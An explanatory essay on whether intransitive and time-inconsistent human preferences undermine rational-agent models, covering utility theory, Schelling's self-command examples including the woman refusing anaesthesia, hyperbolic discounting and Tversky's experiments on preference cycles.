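# Do intransitive and inconsistent human preferences undermine rational-agent models?

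## What does a rational-agent model assume about preferences?

A rational-agent model describes an agent, usually a person or a firm, that ranks the available options and takes the highest-ranked one. Economists build such models to predict behaviour, and philosophers use them to work out what it would be reasonable to do. The models put few limits on what the agent wants. A man who reliably picks the most painful option counts as rational in this sense, as long as his picks follow a ranking. But the models require the agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. The best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

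People's preferences do not always fit the assumptions of rational-agent models. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or want one thing in the evening and the opposite in the morning. Whether such choices are mistakes or evidence that the models are wrong depends on which assumption they break.

### Ranking options two at a time

A preference in this literature is always a comparison. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe preferences as answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options, with three possible answers: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard the two as equally desirable. The answers show which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so someone who loves x and hates y gives the same answer as someone who slightly prefers x.

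The formal definitions start from one relation. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as preferred as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. Three conditions on these relations matter here:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. She leaves no question blank.
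- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences, however long, leads back to its starting point.

Transitivity is the more demanding of the last two. If an agent with transitive preferences prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, so she cannot prefer C to A and complete a cycle. But preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic, as a well-known example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her preferences are intransitive because a chain of indifference connects two cups between which she is not indifferent. They are not cyclic,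 because she only ever strictly prefers a cup with less sugar to one with more.

### Why a cycle has no utility numbers

A utility representation assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number and tied options have the same one. Take an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her numbers would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

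which makes u(A) greater than itself. Trying other numbers does not help. "Greater than" is a transitive relation among numbers, and the agent's preferences are not transitive, so no assignment can copy the one into the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that preferences over a finite set of options have a utility representation exactly when they are complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the harder half, that complete and transitive preferences have such a representation, by constructing one. They assign 1 to the options the agent likes least, 2 to the least liked of those that remain, and so on until every option has a number. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a least liked option at every stage. The cycle has no least liked option, because each of A, B and C beats one of the others, so the procedure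 cannot assign even the first number.

Utility numbers record only the order of an agent's preferences. If 1, 2 and 3 represent someone's preferences, so do −17, 5 and 1,000. The numbers do not measure pleasure, although "utility" once meant that. Nineteenth-century economists mostly derived preference from pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way of measuring pleasure, and after him economists treated preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of representing it. An agent can therefore "maximise utility" without having any quantity in mind.

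With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a utility function can represent someone's preferences. Consider someone who ranks bundles of two finely divisible goods by the amount of the first, and looks at the second only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but Gérard Debreu proved that no ordinary utility function represents them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Preferences*). This gap is technical, whereas cycles rule out a utility function on any set of options, finite or infinite.

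### Adding risk

Most decisions involve chance, and ranking the outcomes in order of preference is not enough to make them. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only represent the order, we could replace the 5 with 10, and the second gamble would look better, with an average of 5.

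John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by looking at preferences over lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her ranking of lotteries satisfies the condition above.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good to her as B.
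- Independence: if she finds A at least as preferred as B, she still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third option.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The converse also holds. An expected utility maximiser is any agent whose choices between risky options fit this pattern, whether or not she calculates expected utilities. These utilities give more information than the order of her preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale from 0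 (Amsterdam) to 1 (Cardiff).

This theorem uses transitivity in two ways. First, transitivity allows the outcomes to be ranked from best to worst. Second, it connects the steps of the proof, which replaces a lottery's prizes one at a time with equally good gambles between the best and worst outcomes. Independence implies that each replacement leaves the lottery equally good, and transitivity then implies that the final lottery is exactly as good as the original. Once every lottery has been converted this way, any two differ only in the chance of the best outcome, so they can be compared by that number. Without transitivity, the agent could be like the coffee drinker, indifferent at each replacement but far from indifferent between the original lottery and the final one.

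People can violate the other axioms and still have transitive preferences. Maurice Allais gave the most famous example in 1953. In a version with 100 tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets which paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either option. According to the independence axiom, that change should not matter. These people are not expected utility maximisers, but their preferences can still be transitive, since a single ranking of the four options fits both choices. Evidence against expected utility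 theory is therefore not automatically evidence against transitivity.

### Inferring preferences from choices

So far preference has meant a state of mind, which a person's choices may never show. People have preferences about paintings in museums they will never visit, for example. Economists, however, mostly observe purchases. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. This led to the idea of revealed preference, which the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* defines at its core as the claim that someone who chooses x when he might have chosen y reveals a preference for x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists today instead take preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. On this view a choice is evidence of a preference,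 but it can be misleading evidence.

Preferences can be inferred from choices only if the choices are consistent across menus. The Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give the exact conditions for a finite set of options, where the agent chooses from every possible menu and may name several options as equally good. Property α requires that an option among the best on a large menu also be among the best on any smaller menu that contains it. Property β requires that if two options are both among the best on a small menu, then on any larger menu that includes the small one, either both are among the best or neither is. Choices satisfy α and β exactly when some complete and transitive preference relation would produce them.

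Condition α rules out cyclic choices. Suppose an agent takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and must then choose from all three. If she takes A, α requires her to take A from the pair A and C, but she takes C from that pair. Taking B conflicts in the same way with her choice of A over B, and taking C conflicts with her choice of B over C. α also rules out many choice patterns without cycles. An agent who must choose exactly one option from each of the three pairs and from the full menu can do so in 24 ways, and only six of these, one for each strict ranking of A, B and C, satisfy α.

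A less obvious assumption is that preferences are complete. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory extends expected utility to cases where agents supply their own probabilities, wanted decisions, not answers to introspective questions, to settle what a person prefers. Sugden argues in *Rational Choice* (1991) that this presupposes completeness, because a shopper with no preference between two options still has to buy one of them, and the purchase then reveals nothing about what they prefer.

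### Five patterns that people call inconsistent

"Inconsistent" can mean at least five things, only one of which is a cycle of preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of a true cycle, set in 1955. A candidate is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the salary gap between them is large. If he holds all three preferences at once, about the same three contracts, he violates both transitivity and acyclicity.

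Suppose someone sets her alarm for six on Sunday night because she prefers a run to another hour in bed, but at six on Monday she prefers the hour in bed. This is a preference reversal over time. Her ranking is consistent on each day, though the order of the two options has changed. Transitivity is a condition on a single set of preferences, and she has had two. Her preferences violate it only if those from both days are treated as one set, which needs its own argument.

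A third problem is that choices can depend on the menu or the wording. Suppose a diner chooses the cheaper of two wines, but switches to the other when a third, much more expensive wine is added to the list. He has violated property α, although his choices from pairs might never form a cycle. Some defenders of α and β reply that the conditions apply only when changing the menu gives no new information about the options, and the diner may well learn something about the restaurant from a long wine list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that one can identify where the conditions apply without appealing to conditions of much the same type.

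Wording can have a similar effect. Osborne and Rubinstein's online questionnaire had nine holiday packages, which make 36 pairs. One package was a weekend in Paris with a four-star hotel and food of quality 17 for $574, and another listed the same features in a different order. Almost everyone was indifferent between these two. Yet a quarter of the participants ranked a third package, which had better food and a slightly worse hotel for $560, differently against the two descriptions. If the descriptions count as two options, these people have intransitive preferences. If they count as one, these people have no settled preference between that weekend and the third package, which is a different problem. Deciding which differences make options different is called the individuation of options, and a surprising number of disputes about transitivity depend on it.

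The effects of time and menus are both forms of context dependence, in which a preference between two options varies with the agent's state, the other options available or how the choice is presented. Choices can also vary randomly, without any change in context. Someone who has tea on some mornings and coffee on others may be nearly indifferent between them. This kind of noise can look like a cyclic preference. Someone who chose between each pair of three options by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible results, or a quarter of the time, despite having no cyclic preference.

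In the holiday questionnaire, only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses were free of transitivity violations. But the nine packages form 84 sets of three, and the average participant broke transitivity in only 9.5 of them, about 11%. Someone picking at random among the three permitted answers to each question would break it in 14 cases out of 27, or just over half, so the respondents were far from guessing. Osborne and Rubinstein call the questionnaire long and exhausting, and we can't tell from these totals how much of the 11% is noise, how much is due to wording and how much is real intransitivity.

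Sugden illustrates the last case, a missing preference, with Jane, who must choose between £10 for certain and £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024. She wants the £15,000 very much but cannot weigh that desire against the long odds, so she does not know which she prefers. She still does not know when the certain sum rises to £10.01, though she easily prefers £10.01 to £10. An economist who records "I don't know" as indifference will find that Jane violates transitivity, because she is recorded as indifferent between the gamble and each sum but prefers one sum to the other. If instead she has no preference where she reports none, she violates completeness but not transitivity. When forced to choose, she may pick at random or be swayed by incidental wording, so a missing preference can also be mistaken for either of those patterns.

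Completeness is also the axiom that theorists give up most readily. Many hold that rationality governs the preferences a person has but does not require her to have one about everything. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that she could add the missing preferences without violating the other requirements. Jane meets this condition, since she could rank the gamble above both sums or below both.

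Of the five patterns, only the cycle fully breaks transitivity as defined. A series of ties in which the first and last options are not tied, as with the coffee cups, breaks it in a milder way. The other patterns break it only on a particular reading of the evidence.

### Description, rationality and prediction

The axioms also have more than one use, and a counterexample to one use may not matter for another. Some economists use them only to describe how people behave, and keep them as long as their predictions are accurate. Sugden reports that these economists mean little more by "rational" than "consistent with the theory". Savage instead wanted to use the axioms to "police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. Gustafsson also defends them as requirements of rationality, because people who violate them can end up paying for what they could have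 kept for free. Economics tends to mix description with advice. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, a chapter in a Cambridge book on economics, notes that this would be odd in a natural science such as chemistry, which does not advise the molecules it studies.

A third use of rational-agent models is to predict what highly capable agents will be like, including AI systems that nobody has built yet. This use relies on the coherence argument. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory will in some situations pursue a dominated strategy, one that is sure to end worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another available strategy. Capable agents will avoid such losses, so they will obey the axioms.

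Holiday-makers who contradict themselves on question 31 are a problem for the axioms as a description of how people choose, but hardly a problem for them as requirements of rationality, just as errors in long division are hardly a problem for arithmetic. If anything, Osborne and Rubinstein's remark that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out their intransitivities, and then change their answers, suggests that they accept the requirement they failed to meet. A good argument that some cycle is reasonable would count against the requirement, but it would not show how often people's preferences are cyclic. Human lapses bear on the prediction about capable agents only if such lapses persist as ability grows. The philosophical argument is a bigger problem for that prediction, because if breaking the axioms need not be a mistake, it is less clear why agents would stop breaking them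 as they get smarter. Competition or training might still push them to stop for other reasons.

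## What does Schelling's woman in labour show?

Thomas Schelling was an American economist who worked mostly on bargaining and nuclear deterrence and shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. In a lecture published in 1984, he described an "increasingly familiar occurrence" in which a pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during delivery. In the version given in Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, she may even ask for nitrous oxide (a gas that dulls pain) to be unavailable, so that she cannot use it if she changes her mind.

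An agent who always picks her top option from a menu has no reason to make such a request, because she can ignore any extra options she doesn't want. This woman wants a shorter menu because she expects to choose something from the longer one that she now rejects. She has made only one choice so far, and she only predicts the opposite one. Schelling called the phenomenon "anticipatory self-command" and thought it fitted badly into a discipline concerned with rational decision and optimisation over time.

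Schelling (1982) had worked out the theory behind the example two years earlier. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith is coming to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Three sailors hold Ahab down while he begs them not to let it happen. He is lucid and knows what an unsealed wound will do to him. The sailors ignore him, and when the story resumes, he shows no regret about the burning and no grudge against the men. Schelling assumes that his audience will side with the sailors, against what Ahab clearly says he wants.

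### Moods and rival selves

Most changes in what people want are nothing like this. Someone who has just eaten breakfast has no appetite for dinner, but he can still say sensibly what he would like for dinner, because he wants his evening preferences to decide what he eats then. A traveller who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his hotel room has a television. In Schelling's test case, the traveller asks for a room without a television because he knows he will want to watch it, and he would even pay extra for such a room.

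Schelling suggests that in the normal case each person is like a series of momentary selves under a "timeless superself", a manager who treats them all evenhandedly. In the other case there is no such manager. The selves take turns in command, and at least some of them have strong preferences about what happens during another's turn. A smoker wants a cigarette when the craving comes, but at other times he wants never to smoke, even when the craving returns. Schelling says that people behave *as if* they had two selves. He would rather not commit himself on whether they really do, although by the end of the lecture he sees no clear reason to rule it out.

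Without a manager to weigh their wishes, the selves must play a strategic game against each other. They can hardly negotiate, since they are never present at the same time, but the self in command can take options away from the next one. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces this idea back to Schelling's work on bargaining in the 1950s. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet that will cost him $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller has to believe that he won't go above $16,000. By the second half of the 1970s, when Schelling sat on a committee on substance abuse, he was applying the same tactic to conflicts inside one person.

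Such self-binding is common, as when people put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) describes the Christmas savings accounts that American banks offered, which committed customers to weekly deposits until November. The accounts sometimes paid less interest than ordinary savings, and people accepted this because the bank was protecting the money from them. Schelling had also heard of a company dining room that took lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and served people only what they had ordered then. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984), the lecture with the childbirth example, advises people who make rules for themselves to draw clear lines, require notice before any relapse and permit no exceptions.

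The law gives little help here. Schelling points out that nobody can make a legally binding promise to himself, and that the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. A dieter can't oblige a weight-loss clinic to keep him when he asks to leave. An obstetrician's promise to withhold the gas has much the same weakness, because the woman he made it to can release him from it when she asks for the gas. It is therefore safest for her to make sure that there is no gas in the building.

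### Why a reversal is not a cycle

Schelling concludes that when a person's values alternate, we should not expect their choices to be transitive, to ignore irrelevant alternatives or to stay stable over short periods. He compares such a person to a small committee. Kenneth Arrow and others had convinced many economists that a group's decisions need not look like those of one rational individual, and Schelling suggests that some individuals, for some decisions, are more like a group.

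The woman in labour has one ranking and later another, like the runner who would rather stay in bed when the alarm goes off. Beforehand she prefers a birth without pain relief, and in labour she prefers one with it. Her preferences are not cyclic, though. Even merging the two rankings wouldn't produce a cycle, because nobody can strictly prefer each of two options to the other at the same moment, so a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three options.

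Adding a third option can make a reversal look like a cycle. Suppose the hospital offers gas (G) and an epidural (E), which relieves more of the pain. During pregnancy the woman's ranking is N ≻ G ≻ E, since she wants as little medication as possible. In labour it is E ≻ G ≻ N. A researcher asks her to choose between N and G and between G and E during pregnancy, and between E and N in labour. Her answers are N over G, G over E and E over N, which form a cycle even though she never had cyclic preferences.

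In this sense, Schelling is right about transitivity. To show that the woman's preferences were cyclic, the researcher would have to ask her all three questions while she was in the same condition. Her case is better evidence against another assumption, built into many models with little discussion, that one ranking holds for the whole period they cover. A defender of that assumption might count "relief, in labour" as a separate option, but that raises its own problems.

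### What could make her change her mind?

Learning could explain why the woman changes her mind about the gas, but it doesn't easily explain why she asked for the gas cupboard to be empty. A woman who has never given birth may underestimate the pain and rationally revise her plan when she discovers her mistake. Her beliefs would have changed but not her underlying preferences, as when someone orders a dish, hears that it contains nuts and orders another. But people who expect to learn something important usually keep their options open until they do. She would ask for the gas to be out of reach only if she thought the pain would distort her judgement instead of informing it.

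Another possibility is that her preference depends on her state, in the way that hunger affects what people want to eat. This form of context dependence explains why she wants relief only when she is in pain, but not why she tries to overrule her later wishes. People who know they will be hungry in the evening don't usually try to stop themselves from eating dinner. Either she can't imagine the pain well enough to take her later preference seriously, or she can imagine it and still thinks that the preference shouldn't count.

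Schelling gives an example from his own childhood that bears on both explanations. After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's expedition to Antarctica, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He was warm at bedtime when he removed the blanket. In the night he woke too cold to fetch it, cursed the boy who had removed it and resolved to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime he was warm again, and he always made the same decision. Learning can't be the whole explanation, because one bad night should have taught him all he needed to know, yet his preference kept changing with how warm he was.

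### The discounting explanation

A third account needs neither ignorance nor pain. People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and the way its value falls with delay can be enough to reverse a preference. In hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a reward is

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. Suppose k is 1 per day. Relief is worth 6 to the woman at the moment of labour, and having given birth without medication is worth 10 to her a day later. Thirty days ahead, relief has a value of 6/31, or about 0.19, and the unmedicated birth has a value of 10/32, or about 0.31, so she refuses relief. In labour, relief is worth the full 6 and the unmedicated birth is worth 10/2 = 5. She accepts.

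Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, this can't happen. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor δ, so V = Aδᴰ. If labour is D days away, the ratio of the two values is

10δᴰ⁺¹ / 6δᴰ = 10δ/6.

D has cancelled out. At every date, she prefers the unmedicated birth if δ is above 0.6 and relief if it is below. Even if she is very impatient, her plans won't change as labour approaches. The table compares the hyperbola with exponential discounting at δ = 0.9.

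| Days before labour | Relief, hyperbolic | Unmedicated birth, hyperbolic | Relief, exponential | Unmedicated birth, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 5.40 | 8.10 |
| ½ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.69 | 8.54 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |

Robert Strotz worked out the general problem in a 1955–56 paper that Schelling calls pioneering. If the discount on a reward depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting guarantees that a person will later want to carry out the plan she makes now. Someone who discounts differently and foresees that she will want to abandon her plan can bind herself in advance or settle for the best plan that she will actually follow. Economists call the failure to stick to such plans time inconsistency or dynamic inconsistency. The slides of *Procrastination Talk* (2014) stress that this failure counts as a bias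 only relative to the exponential model, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937.

Strotz's approach makes rival selves look unnecessary. Simon (1990), in *The Theory of Binding Commitments Simplified and Extended*, argues this about people who forgo anaesthesia, quit smoking or save. He reduces Strotz's formalism to three present-value equations and claims that the same framework covers many ordinary commercial transactions. The hyperbola above implies, without a second self, that the pregnant woman will want the gas removed at any time up to half a day before labour.

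Schelling had objected in 1980 to the discounting account, according to which someone who reaches for a drink has merely started to discount the future at a high rate. He thought this might describe a person who lives as if there were no tomorrow. But people also give in when they know they will be disgusted with themselves the next morning, and others scratch their hives furiously although the itching gets worse almost at once. To explain such behaviour, the rate would have to be something like 100% per hour or per minute, which compounds to an enormous annual rate. He also doubted that the resolute person was more far-sighted. A man who vows to run three miles every morning may care about his health in old age, or he may just have forgotten how unpleasant running is.

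The calculator objection works against a constant discount rate. At 100% per hour, a reward a year away is worth its full value divided by 2^8,760, a number with 2,638 digits. A hyperbolic discount curve can be just as steep at the start without this result. If it halves the value of a reward over the first hour, a reward a year away keeps 1/8,761 of its value, which is very little but not absurd. The point about forgetting is harder to answer because the formula takes the 6 and the 10 as given. If the woman underestimates the pain when she is pregnant, the 6 is too low, and the discount rate may not be what changes her mind.

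The remaining account is Schelling's own, a conflict between two selves. Schelling's selves can have different goals and tastes, whereas a hyperbolic discounter applies one formula all her life and disagrees with her earlier self only because she stands at a different point in time. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1984) held that the standard theory of rational choice cannot formulate a conflict between preference systems within one person, and that familiar maxims fail in such a conflict, including the maxim that more choice always makes people better off. Simon's equations show that the second claim does not depend on the first, since a hyperbolic discounter can also gain from having fewer options. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist whose work on impulsiveness Schelling admired, criticizes some later models related to the two-selves idea. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), he questions models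 that rely on incompatible goals in different brain centres, and complains that economists' models of self-control leave out what happens while the temptation is present.

### Evidence from the delivery room

The four explanations lead to different predictions about when women will change their minds and whether they will change them back. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Jay Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) examined both by measuring women's preferences about anaesthesia roughly a month before labour, in early labour, in active labour and a month after the birth. A month before labour and in early labour, the women preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, but a month after the birth they had shifted back.

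The return of her earlier preference is the hardest part to explain as learning. A woman who has discovered that labour hurts more than she expected should still know it a month later, and should still want relief if asked about it. She might have forgotten. Schelling remarks that memories of pain are notoriously unreliable, and recalls someone saying that the drug his wife had for their first child didn't make the birth hurt less and only kept her from remembering the pain. But adding forgetting brings the learning explanation much closer to the claim that her preference depends on whether she is in pain.

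The timing of the switch counts against simple versions of hyperbolic discounting. With the numbers used above, the woman switches half a day before she would need relief. Other numbers would move the switching point, but if women differ in how they discount, some should change their minds before the serious pain starts. The shift Christensen-Szalanski found came with active labour, so it looks more like an effect of pain than of the time remaining.

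Another version of discounting avoids this problem. Suppose the woman gives full value to whatever is immediate and half value to everything later, no matter how much later. Relief is then worth 3 and the unmedicated birth 5, both a month ahead and half a day ahead. These values hold until she is in pain and relief is immediate, when relief becomes worth 6 and the unmedicated birth is still worth 5. Economists call such preferences present-biased. This version predicts a sudden switch at about the time when the women switched.

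So the study weakens the learning explanation but doesn't distinguish state dependence from present bias. It was small, and labour confounds the two because the pain grows as relief becomes immediate. To separate them, researchers could ask a woman in active labour what she would want for another birth a year later. If present bias explains her choice, she should accept relief now but refuse it for next year, whereas if the pain has changed what she values, she may well want it both times. Researchers could also ask women on the morning of a planned induction, when labour is hours away and they aren't yet in pain. Some of these women should already have switched to wanting relief if a smooth hyperbola describes their discounting, but none should have if pain alone causes the switch.

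Neither test would show that she has two selves. Schelling's best evidence for two selves is that people pay to restrict themselves, as the savers did with their Christmas accounts, but a discounter who foresees her own reversal will also pay. Scheming by both selves would be stronger evidence. In a footnote, Schelling reports a proposal by Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, that usually only one self plans ahead while the other cares only about the current episode. Schelling himself thought that the weaker self was often just as cunning. A smoker who hides a spare packet during a craving, so that tomorrow's resolution will fail, fits this picture of two strategists fairly well. A woman in labour who asks for the gas isn't scheming in this way. The two selves describe her conflict vividly but explain little that pain and present bias don't already explain.

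### Whose preference should count?

Even a complete explanation of the reversal would not settle which preference is the woman's real one. This matters for rational-agent models because, if one preference were an error, an economist could build the model on the other preference and treat the reversal as a lapse. Elster thought the difference in foresight was a reason to regard the planning self as the authentic one.

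Schelling is less sure. At first he thought Ahab's case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since if the sailors hurt one man to save another, the gratitude of the man they saved would not show that they had done right. He imagines recovering from the iron, thanking everyone and hearing that his other leg needs the same treatment. He wonders whether he would then take back his thanks, in case they thought he wanted it done again. He also notices that the judges in these cases are never impartial. He writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say in what he writes about getting up.

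Schelling tentatively concludes that he does not know how to tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth. Many economists hold that nobody can measure one person's pleasure against another's pain, and Schelling finds comparing the burning Ahab with the surviving Ahab just as impossible as comparing two different men. In practice he sides with the Ahab who wants to live, and he admits that this is taking sides. He also suggests that the search for the authentic self may be a mistake, since both selves can be authentic. If they are, the bystander still has to decide how to treat two parties with opposite needs, even though they share one body.

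Schelling does expect people to side with the earlier self in some cases. He imagines a patient who is allergic to anaesthetics and signs a request, before witnesses, that the surgeons continue the operation whatever he screams. He thinks the surgeons will comply, knowing that the patient who signed will be back, and grateful, once the pain has passed. The woman in labour made nearly the same request a month ago. But she can have relief safely, and nobody's life depends on refusing her, so an obstetrician who follows her earlier request needs a better reason than that it came first.

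## Do people's preferences really run in cycles?

The women who asked for pain relief had one ranking before labour and another during it. In a true cycle, a person holds three or more preferences at the same time that lead back to the first option, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Several researchers looked for such cycles in the 1950s and early 1960s without finding a clear case. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought that people would rarely show a consistent cycle unless the researcher had a theory of how one might arise and chose the options to fit it. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he used such a theory to design five gambles.

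| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble pays its prize or nothing. From one row to the next, the prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning rises by 1/24, so the average payoff rises slightly. Participants saw each gamble on a card with the prize printed on it and the chance of winning shown only by the size of the black sector of a disc. They could therefore compare prizes exactly but had to judge the chances by eye.

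### A rule that leads to a cycle

Suppose someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores small differences in it. She compares the black sectors first. If one is clearly larger, she takes that gamble, and if they look about the same, she takes the one with the bigger prize. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the prize matters only when the chances tie, just as the second letter matters in a dictionary only when the first letters tie. It is a semiorder because small differences count as ties.

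Say she ignores any difference of up to 2/24. Her choices are then:

- a or b: the chances differ by 1/24, which she ignores, so she takes a for its bigger prize.
- b or c, c or d, d or e: the same reasoning gives b, c and d.
- a or e: the chances differ by 4/24, which she does not ignore, so she takes e.

She prefers gamble a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, but she also prefers e to a. In each of the first four choices, the gamble she prefers has slightly worse odds, and the difference is too small to matter to her. Between a and e, those four differences add up to one that is large enough to matter.

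The cycle depends on where her threshold lies, and a low enough or high enough threshold would make her ranking transitive. If she noticed every difference of 1/24, she would always choose by the odds and rank the gambles from e down to a. If she ignored even a difference of 4/24, she would always choose by the prize and rank them from a down to e.

People may use similar rules outside the laboratory. Tversky describes an employer who wants the most intelligent candidate but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so he treats a gap of up to three points as a tie and hires the more experienced person. Tversky also describes a man buying a basic car for $2,089 who adds power steering, a radio and power brakes one at a time, since each costs little compared with the car. When the price reaches $2,593, the buyer may find he would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras.

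### What Tversky found

In a first session, Tversky had 18 Harvard undergraduates choose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. He invited back the eight who mostly took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and mostly took e over a. They came once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

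Six of the eight participants chose in a cycle, always in the predicted direction, if we count a gamble as preferred when they took it more than half the time. Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. The first participant took a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. Another participant later described his method, which was almost exactly the lexicographic semiorder. When Tversky asked whether this method could lead to intransitivity, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The students in general were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

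In a second experiment, Tversky replaced the gambles with imaginary college applicants, described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told 36 students that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen passed a similar first session, and he then made up new applicants for each of them, based on the size of difference that student seemed to ignore. Their choices formed a cycle in about 31% of the sets of three applicants. He calculated that noisy choices around a transitive ranking would give about 20%, and noisy choices from a lexicographic semiorder about 30%. One student, confronted with his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

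Critics have complained ever since about how Tversky selected his participants. He replied, correctly, that picking people in advance doesn't affect whether a particular person then chooses in cycles. He wanted to know whether anyone could be made to do so reliably. But he picked the eight students because they had already begun to choose in cycles, so their results can't show how common this is.

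He also showed how much the results depend on the gambles. He tested another 36 students, without preselecting them, in one session with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met his earlier selection standard with the original set, six with a set that had larger gaps between the chances of winning, and eight with a set that had smaller gaps between the prizes.

### Cycles without ignoring anything

The lexicographic semiorder throws information away, and one might suspect that this is what causes the cycle. Tversky's second model shows that it need not be. In the additive difference model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. She prefers x to y when

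φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0.

Here u₁ is the value she puts on the first attribute, such as the prize, and φ₁ converts a difference in that value into a weight for or against x. The other terms do the same for the other attributes.

*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two gambles d steps apart. The bigger prize has an advantage of d and the better odds have an advantage of 0.4d², so the advantage of the better odds grows faster as the gambles get further apart.

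| Steps apart | Weight of the bigger prize | Weight of the better odds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Bigger prize |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | Bigger prize |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | Better odds |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | Better odds |

This person takes a over c and c over e, but e over a. She has weighed every difference, including the smallest.

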